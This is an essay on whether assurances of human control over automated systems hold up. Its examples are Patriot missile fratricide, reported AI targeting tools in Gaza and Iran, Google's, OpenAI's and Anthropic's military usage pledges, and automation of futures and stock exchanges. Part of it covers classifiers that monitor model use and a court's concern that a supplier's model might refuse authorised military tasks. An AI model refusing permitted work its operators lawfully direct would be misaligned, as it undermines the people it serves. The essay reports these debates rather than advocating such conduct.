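The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties.

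There were so few real missiles that the two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US units, even though they were a tiny share of all friendly flights. The board thought a largely automatic system with trusting operators would suit a heavy missile attack, but it was a poor match for a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

The board recommended "more operator involvement and control", but the Air Force had already gone further. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically authorised the shot. Hawley thinks this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to get permission when a ballistic missile is coming. Luckily, no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in January 2017. The 1984 guidance is therefore labelled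 "reversed", although it was the Air Force that restored human approval after the Army had given it up.

The Army changed the Patriot's hardware, software and procedures, and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. Yet when it tested upgraded software a few years later, errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. Crews also kept moving to other jobs before they became proficient.

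Military rules had long required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it. Hawley complains that officials thought even "a warm body" at the control station met the requirement, and argues that a system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. *Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the design process. Testers had found that the Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed the flaw or covered it in training, and even experienced operators would have had little time to overrule the computer and little information to go on. The Tornado case gives some support to both views. Better training would not have revealed the broken transponder, but a crew taught to wait might have seen that the supposed missile was an aircraft.

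### Twenty seconds per target

A Patriot crew has to act within a minute or so because a real missile would hit soon after. Officers who approve a strike on a suspected militant's home usually have no such deadline, so a very short review is harder to excuse.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation of Lavender, software that it said the Israeli military was using to mark suspected militants in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of people with little human oversight. It also reported that, early in the war, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why it had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source described the human role as often a "rubber stamp". The source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on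 a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

The investigation also reported that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). UPI (2024) reports that Lavender marked 37,000 people. At the review time per person, the whole list would have needed little human attention.

| Time per target | Total for 37,000 targets | Eight-hour days for one person |
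|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 26 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 385 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 4,625 |

Ten officers could clear the whole list in under three days at 20 seconds per target, but would need more than 460 working days at an hour per target. These totals are only illustrative, because officers may not have reviewed everyone on the list and one person's habit may not have been typical.

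If the 10 per cent figure applied to the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that the target was male would have caught only the women among them. Even if half were women, which seems unlikely, about 1,850 men would have passed.

The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account in a reply to the *Guardian*. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people confirmed as eligible for attack. It said that its directives require analysts to make "independent examinations" of targets, and that each target needs its own assessment of expected civilian harm.

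Parts of the two accounts are compatible. Officers in a hurry can use a database as a target list even if it has no official status as one. They can also be ordered to examine each target without being told how long to spend on it, and the reply gives no figure. But the two sides disagree about whether the software identified suspected militants. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

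RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully assess the magazine's claims without access to the military's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Those flaws make careful human checks more important, but they do not show whether analysts carried out such checks. The assurance that analysts examine each target independently is therefore unverifiable. If the account of 20-second checks is accurate and such checks were typical, the right label is "kept in wording only."

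### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used AI on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran, mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system's work in a talk quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack and with which munitions. The Decoder reports that the military used AI to pick thousands of targets. Repeating the calculation made for Lavender would require knowing how many people reviewed those targets and for how long.

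On 28 February, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, beside a naval base in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Most estimates of the death toll range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children.

Most of the evidence suggests that old data caused the strike on the Iranian school. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and that officials thought human error was the likely cause. Central Command had taken the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, citing CNN, adds that an agency database still labelled the building a military site. The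 Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school.

In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's software for developing targets had repeatedly displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence. Three sources told the network that the warnings were ignored for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the Minab school strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

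A Bloomberg investigation in September reported a larger role for AI. Erfan (2026) summarises it in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. The article's headline is much stronger than the officials' account. Overreliance is a human failing, and it can occur even when software accurately repeats a bad record. None of these accounts establishes that an AI system chose the school or mistook it for a barracks.

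### Did the reviewers have a chance?

Army Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, who works with AI, defends the process in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). He writes that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike and commanders make the final decision. By his account, AI was probably not to blame for Minab, because people had validated the target with satellite images and intelligence reviews.

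The people who reviewed the Minab targets seem to have had more time than a Patriot crew. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, people would have checked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, though they had many others to review.

They were worse off for information. Satellite images showed that somebody had added new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer had to compare old and new images to notice. Software could make that comparison, but by common practice it did so only after a reviewer had flagged something odd. A reviewer with an outdated file therefore needed a reason for suspicion before getting the check that would have supplied one. (It is unclear whether anybody asked for it in this case.)

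CNN's account is more damaging to Fecteau's defence, because it means the military had been told its data might be stale and went ahead. Humans did stay in the loop, as Fecteau says, but if they were only confirming that the target matched its file, that check could not reveal an error in the file. Fecteau has a similar worry, that operators increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it".

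According to the available accounts, humans made the final decision in the Minab strike, so it does not contradict Admiral Cooper's promise, made 11 days later, that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

The official findings could show who saw the warnings and what the software contributed. The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted an initial report in April, according to lawmakers cited by KEYT. Central Command then kept the report. In early July the Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final account after more than 120 days. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a new demand from Congress on 13 July. The review was still unreleased when Bloomberg described it in September.

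That month, at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics of AI targeting warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). More software is a reasonable response to this kind of error, because an automatic comparison with a public map might have flagged the school without a reviewer first becoming suspicious. But the targeting software reportedly gave warnings before Minab, so a new check will help only if officers in a hurry cannot skip it.

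## Technology companies' promises about autonomous weapons

In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million to build military prototypes, according to Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each publicly ruled out some weapons work for their AI. A supplier can refuse to sell, but such promises are hard for it to keep by itself, because once its software runs on a secret network, somebody else decides how to use it.

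### Google

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, the forerunner of the targeting system that the military later used in Iran. Google let the contract lapse. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury".

Google's *AI Principles* went further than a promise to keep a human in the loop, because they excluded weapons even if a soldier approved every shot. They still left room for software whose principal purpose is not injury, such as a program that sorts drone footage, even though it can help somebody choose a target. Google also said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. It called the principles "concrete standards" but also wrote in them that "this list may evolve".

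On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, DeepMind, explained the change in a company post, *Responsible AI* (Manyika and Hassabis 2025). The reasons they gave included a global competition for leadership in AI and the fact that AI had become a general-purpose technology that was spreading as widely as mobile phones. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security".

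Google's first reason for the change is weak because the old pledge covered only what Google itself designed or deployed, not every use of a widespread product, which no company could vouch for. The argument from competition does explain the change, but Google could have made much the same argument in 2018.

In April 2026 Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow classified work, a Pentagon official and the company confirmed to Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The reported terms come from a single source who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, and Reuters could not verify them, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The contract reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", but states that the AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including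 target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Under the reported terms, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

Two lawyers doubt that the weapons clause in Google's deal with the Pentagon restrains anyone. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says that "should not be used for" only means that such a use would be unwelcome, so ignoring it would not breach the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to be involved between identifying a target and ordering fire. A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) that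 the company still held to the "consensus" against autonomous weapons without such oversight.

The 2018 pledge is labelled "abandoned" because Google withdrew it and then sold its AI on terms that permit some weapons uses. Google still seems to have kept some restraint. On 11 February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had been successful. It withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026).

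### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2023 rules prohibited any military use of its models, a broader ban than Google's. Employees cited in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* said the Pentagon was already using the models then through Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted the ban on military and warfare uses without announcing it, but still told users not to develop or use weapons. The original ban therefore also counts as "abandoned".

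OpenAI's current promise dates from 27 February 2026, when it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the deal reflected the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force", as quoted in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Like Kathleen Hicks's similar assurance, this is not a promise to keep a human in the loop. The next day, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out a firmer red line: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems."

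OpenAI's published contract clause is narrower than that red line. It forbids the Pentagon to use the AI to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Under the clause, the Army could have an OpenAI model pick targets for a drone swarm with nobody watching unless some other rule required human control. Directive 3000.09 requires only that designers allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) suggests that broad human input into where and how to use a weapon may be enough to meet that standard, in which case the clause forbids very little.

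OpenAI says that the Pentagon could not escape the contract's limits by loosening its policy, because the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this misreads American contract law. The published wording gives them some support, because it cites the January 2023 version of the directive by date only in a sentence about testing, and the sentence about human control mentions no date. The disagreement began to matter in practice in June, when Trump ordered the directive rewritten.

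Besides the contract, OpenAI relies on providing its models only over the cloud, not on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's own computer. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is a good argument about drones under heavy jamming, like those in Ukraine, but a weapon with a working link could receive its targets from a model in a distant data centre.

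OpenAI also promises to keep its own security-cleared staff "in the loop". These staff look after the software, and OpenAI has published nothing that lets them approve or refuse a strike. According to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, Altman told employees that week, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

Outsiders cannot verify what the Pentagon agreed to, including OpenAI's red line on weapons, because the full contract is not public. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced a version of OpenAI's earlier, unclassified agreement that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed contract, then retracted the confirmation. OpenAI says that it rejected the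 phrase and that the final text does not contain it. The classified agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the first of these companies to put a model on classified networks, and the military reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran. On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused a Pentagon demand to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

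Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. By that definition, Anthropic would seem to accept a weapon with a human on the loop, such as a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. Amodei also did not promise to refuse fully autonomous weapons forever. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was too unreliable to power them and the guardrails they needed did not exist. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

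During the negotiations, Anthropic entered the drone swarm contest that Google left, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). This is consistent with the company's position if its proposal had people supervising the swarm, but the proposal is not public.

Accounts also differ on who was trying to change the terms. The Brennan Center describes Anthropic as seeking a promise from the military. Amodei says the company's contracts had never included the two uses. The blogger Zvi partly supports Amodei in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, writing that the original contract had no clause allowing all lawful uses and that the request for one came later. But he adds that outsiders don't know how many of the protections were in the contract itself.

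The Pentagon had threatened to cancel the work, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. On 27 February Trump ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company, and on 4 March the Pentagon confirmed the supply chain designation in a letter.

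Hegseth had made the designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the military has wide latitude in choosing its suppliers but found that it had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic, according to a CNN report quoted by CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. It called the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

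As far as public reports show, in December 2026 the Pentagon is still allowed to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the wider bans are still blocked. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials planned to move all classified work to other models by that month. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering a further appeal.

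As far as can be told from public evidence, Anthropic has kept its promise. The dispute became public less than a year ago, but the company has held to the promise at a cost it estimates at billions of dollars in lost business.

### What a supplier can see and enforce

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it observe classified use? | Its protesting staff say no | It says yes, through its cloud software and cleared staff | Not public |
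| Who interprets the limits? | The government in practice, since Google has no veto | The contract defers to law and to policy that the Pentagon writes | It wanted the contract to exclude a whole category of weapon |
| What follows a breach? | Perhaps nothing, if "should not" is not binding | It could end the contract | Not public |

In an open letter on the day Google signed its classified deal, more than 600 employees argued that the company's representatives could not know how the military used the technology. They concluded that the only safe course was to refuse all classified work. OpenAI, by contrast, says its cloud lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It runs classifiers, which are programs that scan a model's inputs and outputs for forbidden uses.

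A classifier could probably catch a request to write control software for an armed drone, but it would have more trouble telling whether a human was in the loop. If the military asks a model to rank 40 buildings as targets, the request can look identical whether an analyst will study the answer for an hour or another program will pass it straight to a weapon. Staff with security clearances might know how the answer will be used, but Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that non-disclosure clauses may stop a company from explaining publicly how the military has deployed its models.

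Enforcement is even harder. Ending a contract punishes a breach only after it has happened, and a company that did so during a war would face enormous pressure to reconsider. The alternative is to build the limit into the model so that it refuses prohibited uses. This possibility worried the appeals court, whose majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). OpenAI says it keeps full control over its safety software, which would give it a similar power. The Pentagon could make the same argument if it objected to a refusal by an OpenAI model.

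### Who should set the limits

The government argues that elected officials and the law, not a software company's unelected chief executive, should decide what the military may do, and that a commander needs to know a lawful order will not fail because a supplier disapproves. The appeals court called the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation "deeply sobering". Some critics of military AI share part of the concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

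In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei agreed that the military makes military decisions. He left "operational decision-making" to the armed forces but thought a supplier could set terms on "high-level usage areas". Similarly, an engine maker can refuse to certify its engine for a certain kind of aircraft while the air force still decides where to fly. The maker of an AI model also knows more than its customers about where the model fails. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could take its business elsewhere, so he claimed only that a company may decline to sell for some purposes without the government punishing it.

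The government's argument is stronger in principle, but it depends on there being a law to defer to. No American statute sets how much human control a weapon needs, and the main rule is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told senators in May 2026 that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". For these weapons, "any lawful use" therefore comes close to meaning any use the department allows itself. Company policy is no more democratic, since Google and OpenAI both changed theirs without asking anyone outside. A statute would address both problems, and campaigners hoped in April that the dispute would push Congress to put safeguards into the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

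On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight firms, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". It said that having several suppliers would prevent "vendor lock". The agreements also make the Pentagon less dependent on any one company's terms, because it can ask another supplier if one refuses a job.

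## Traders and the exchange floor

Financial exchanges have handed far more decisions to machines than armies are known to have. The public record is also better, because exchanges publish their trading volumes and regulators publish detailed findings after serious failures. Some exchanges assured their members that people would keep making the trades (a human in the loop). Once computers were making most trades, the only assurance left was the weaker one that people would supervise the computers (a human on the loop).

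### Melamed's case for the pit

Traders at Chicago's futures exchanges worked in pits from the 1870s. (A future is a standard contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date.) A pit was a ring of steps where hundreds of people stood and made deals by shouting or using hand signals, a method called open outcry. Palms facing the body meant a bid to buy, and palms facing away meant an offer to sell.

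In *The Mechanics of a Commodity Futures Exchange* (1977), Leo Melamed, chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (the Merc), criticised proposals to automate futures trading. In *Countdown to Liftoff* (2009), a chapter of his memoirs, he recalls having "categorically declared" that futures markets could succeed only with open outcry. Until then, face-to-face dealing had been the only successful way to generate liquidity, a continuous flow of bids and offers.

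Traders did rely on things that a screen could not show. In *Mechanizing the Merc* (2015), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie quotes one who had traded on "noise, smell, look on someone's face". They also had to trust that the other party would not deny a shouted deal after the price moved. Melamed was right that nobody had yet built a successful electronic futures market, but he concluded that nobody could, just as computers were starting to improve very quickly.

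In 1982 Melamed told Junius Peake, who had developed an automated futures exchange in Bermuda, that it "did not have a ghost of a chance". By the time that exchange failed, or soon afterwards, Melamed had begun to think that his article was "sadly mistaken". In January 1986 he watched runners drop some of the paper orders they were rushing to a pit. He had just finished a science-fiction novel about a computer that ran five planets, and he thought a real computer could surely handle the orders. Melamed told this story after electronic trading had won, so his change of mind may have been less neat than it sounds.

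### The pledge to the floor

In August 1987 the Merc's board approved a plan to build an electronic trading system with Reuters, the news and data company. The exchange's members, many of whom earned their living in the pits, then had to approve it in a referendum. The plan's supporters assured them that the system would never trade a pit's products while that pit was open. In his memoirs Melamed calls this "a holy pledge that could not be changed without membership approval". He also chose the system's working name, Post Market Trade, to calm fears about the future of open outcry. The members voted in favour that October, and the system became Globex.

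Melamed expected far more from Globex than the pledge suggested. He wrote to the economist Milton Friedman at the time that it would become the standard system "for all futures and options business". The exchange's history, *Twenty Years of CME Globex* (Labuszewski and Aldinger, 2012), acknowledges that the Merc first sold the system as a convenience for currency traders while its leaders had "a larger vision". Melamed does not seem to have hidden his opinion. In a speech printed in *Financial History* (2022), he recalled telling members in 1986 that the markets of the future would "trade by way of the screen". Members could repeal the pledge, and Melamed's forecast implied that they would eventually want to.

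For several years the Merc could easily keep this promise. Globex opened in June 1992 with 210 screens, and according to WatersTechnology's *Globex Finally Goes Live As CME Plans New Floor*, even its own officials were not counting on it to replace open outcry. MacKenzie reports that it handled fewer than 25,000 contracts a night, at first mostly in French products. One interviewee remembered the terminals at a Japanese bank gathering dust.

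The pledge began to matter in 1997, when the Merc was about to lose a contest with its rival, the Chicago Board of Trade, for the right to offer futures on the Dow Jones share index. The Merc already had a pit for futures on another index, the S&P 500, but each contract was too large for most private investors. Melamed and his allies proposed a smaller version, the E-Mini, that would trade only on Globex, even while the pits were open.

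Many traders called the E-Mini a violation of the 1987 referendum. Melamed replied that it was not the same contract as the one in the pit, and the Merc's lawyer agreed. But from September 1997 the pledge was "kept in wording only". A one-point change in the index soon moved the value of a pit contract by $250 and an E-Mini by $50, so five E-Minis were economically identical to one pit contract. The Merc even put more than a hundred Globex terminals beside the pit so that traders could profit whenever the two prices differed.

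In January 1999 the members voted to drop the pledge altogether, using the procedure it had always allowed, so its final outcome is "abandoned". They had been alarmed by events in Europe, where an all-electronic exchange in Frankfurt had taken nearly all the trade in German government bond futures from LIFFE, London's futures exchange, within a few months. LIFFE had hesitated over the same choice as the Merc. *The Impact of New Technology on the Markets* (Hodson, 1999) reports that at a meeting in July 1997, LIFFE's elected board members split 10–10 between putting most of the exchange's resources into electronic trading and supporting the floor.

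### How the pits emptied

The 1999 vote allowed members to leave the pits, but few left because of it. Labuszewski and Aldinger give the share of the exchange's volume traded on Globex.

| Year | Share on Globex |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 0% |
| 1996 | 1% |
| 1999 | 8% |
| 2001 | 20% |
| 2003 | 44% |
| 2004 | 58% |
| 2007 | 78% |
| 2011 | 84% |

The largest holdout was the pit for Eurodollar futures, which track interest rates on dollars held outside the United States. In 2004 LIFFE announced a competing electronic contract. The Merc's leaders then threatened to close the Eurodollar pit unless at least a quarter of its trading moved to Globex. MacKenzie writes that the move then went faster and further than even they had expected.

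A second change, from people entering orders to programs entering them, got much less attention. Every early plan to automate an exchange that MacKenzie knows of assumed that a person would type in the orders. But Globex filled the earliest order at a given price first, so traders who wanted to exploit price gaps between the E-Mini and the pit needed to be fast. At least two firms adapted computer-game joysticks because they were quicker than keyboards. Other firms wrote programs that read the data meant for the screen and imitated a person pressing the keys. The members had voted on whether trades could leave the pit, but MacKenzie records no vote on whether a person had to make them.

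By February 2015 open outcry accounted for 1 per cent of futures volume at CME Group, the Merc's parent company, which announced that it would close most of its futures pits in Chicago and New York (CME Group, 2015). It later moved the pits' expected last day from 2 July to 6 July. Traders were "disappointed but not surprised", according to Reuters' *CME Group to close most open-outcry futures trading pits* (2015).

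CME Group kept its options pits. An option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell at a set price, and customers combine options in so many ways that people were still better than software at pricing some of the combinations. But average daily volume in the options still trading on the New York floor fell by a further 53 per cent, to 7,500 contracts, and the company decided to close that floor at the end of 2016.

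### What customers gained

Under open outcry, a customer had to pay a broker to take an order into the pit. MacKenzie reports that many customers welcomed automation because it reduced this cost. From late 2000 they could trade directly on Globex, as long as a member firm guaranteed their trades. American and British regulators also mention lower costs and faster trading as benefits of automation, even in documents where they punish firms for losing control of it. The American regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is more guarded and refers to "some decreased costs". Lower fees do not prove that every customer came out ahead, because a large order can also push the price against the person placing it.

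Some of the human judgment that automation removed had worked against customers. The exchanges let brokers trade both for customers and for themselves, and many people suspected groups of brokers of steering profitable orders to one another. In the late 1980s FBI agents worked undercover on both Chicago exchanges, and in August 1989 prosecutors indicted 45 traders and a clerk. In *Impersonal efficiency and the dangers of a fully automated securities exchange*, a review for the British government, Beunza, MacKenzie and colleagues (2011) trace four decades of automation partly to mistrust of such middlemen. They worry about where automation leads, but the mistrust had some basis.

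In their later years, the pits had one clear practical use as a backup for electronic trading. WatersTechnology's *Ghost in the Machine?* describes a technical fault that halted Eurodollar trading on Globex while pit trading continued. The columnist took it as a sign that human intervention would be important "for a long time".

### The Hybrid Market in New York

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) tried to automate without emptying its floor. Nowak (1993), in *A Failure of Communication*, had argued for closing the floor altogether. According to Mondo Visione's *Déjà Vu All Over Again*, the pressure to automate finally came in about 2004, from electronic competitors and the SEC's proposed rules. The exchange responded in 2006 with the Hybrid Market, which The New York Sun's *Floor Brokers Are Braced For Change* described as letting automation "coexist with face-to-face haggling". Customers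 could have an order filled automatically or give it to someone on the floor. Rodolfo Mass, a broker there for almost three decades, was not reassured and told the newspaper that "sometimes speed kills".

Beunza and Millo (2015), in *Blended Automation*, studied the exchange's automation from 2003 to 2012 and were more positive. They use "blended automation" to mean a design that preserves a market's social structure, in this case the network of people on the floor. They use the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 to argue that such a design makes a market more resilient.

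The flash crash seems to have started when a mutual fund used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Minis quickly. Share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in five minutes, and shares in the consultancy Accenture went from about $40 to one cent. Prices had recovered almost completely by 3 p.m. MacKenzie's account also shows a weakness in relying on people to switch machines off. Some trading programs hit their automatic risk limits, and human supervisors shut down others. In both cases, the programs tried to sell what they held, cancelled their orders and stopped trading. Each shutdown may have been sensible for the firm, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers.

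The NYSE closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of Covid-19, and shares traded electronically until it began to let people back in late May. The exchange could evidently run without anyone on the floor, though this doesn't show whether it ran equally well. Today the floor's market makers oversee the opening and closing auctions and have a duty to keep trading orderly in the shares assigned to them, while its brokers mostly handle large or awkward orders. The assurance of 2006 is best labelled "narrowed", because people still use their judgment on the floor but computers match most trades without them.

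### What the rules ask of people and of machines

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, for brokers with direct access to an exchange. It requires automatic controls "reasonably designed" to block orders before they reach the market if the orders are erroneous or duplicates, or would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit. The rule doesn't require anyone to approve individual orders, but people must set the limits, write down the procedures and review at least once a year whether they work. The chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply.

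The EU's main law on the subject, a directive called MiFID II, has a similar division of labour. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity with "limited or no human intervention". Firms must have trading limits and systems that prevent erroneous orders, and must test and monitor those systems. The EU's detailed standards, which took effect in 2018, also require firms to have staff watch the trading in real time and to have a "kill" function that can cancel all of the firm's outstanding orders at once. Britain kept the substance of these rules when it left the EU.

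US and European law, then, allows trading without a person in the loop for each order. It requires people to supervise the trading and automatic controls to slow or halt it in case they react too slowly.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker responsible for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the certificate that the market access rule requires. The wording was faulty, because it said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, but he believed he was certifying that the controls met the rule. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what happened less than five months later. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

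The trouble began with old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's large order into small ones, and a counter stopped it once the large order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one server. Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

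At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the mistake, far longer than the crew of a Phalanx gun gets, but did not know there was one.

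When the market opened, customer orders sent to the eighth server set off Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept buying and selling long after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. This left Knight unintentionally holding $3.5 billion of shares and owing another $3.15 billion of shares.

Senior staff saw the positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had also never told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they tried to repair it while it was trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made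 the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight lost more than $460 million. It also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

People were on the loop throughout, and they had the authority to stop the machine and 45 minutes to do it. The SEC considered this supervision inadequate. One of its main criticisms was that Knight's monitoring tool "relied entirely on human monitoring", when the rule called for limits that would have blocked the orders automatically. It also thought that a simple check of the installation by a second technician before the market opened could have prevented the whole episode.

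### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Nobody at Knight had asked for the unwanted trades, but ten years later a trader at Citigroup's London trading business confirmed a basket of orders more than 7,600 times the intended size. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) investigated, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

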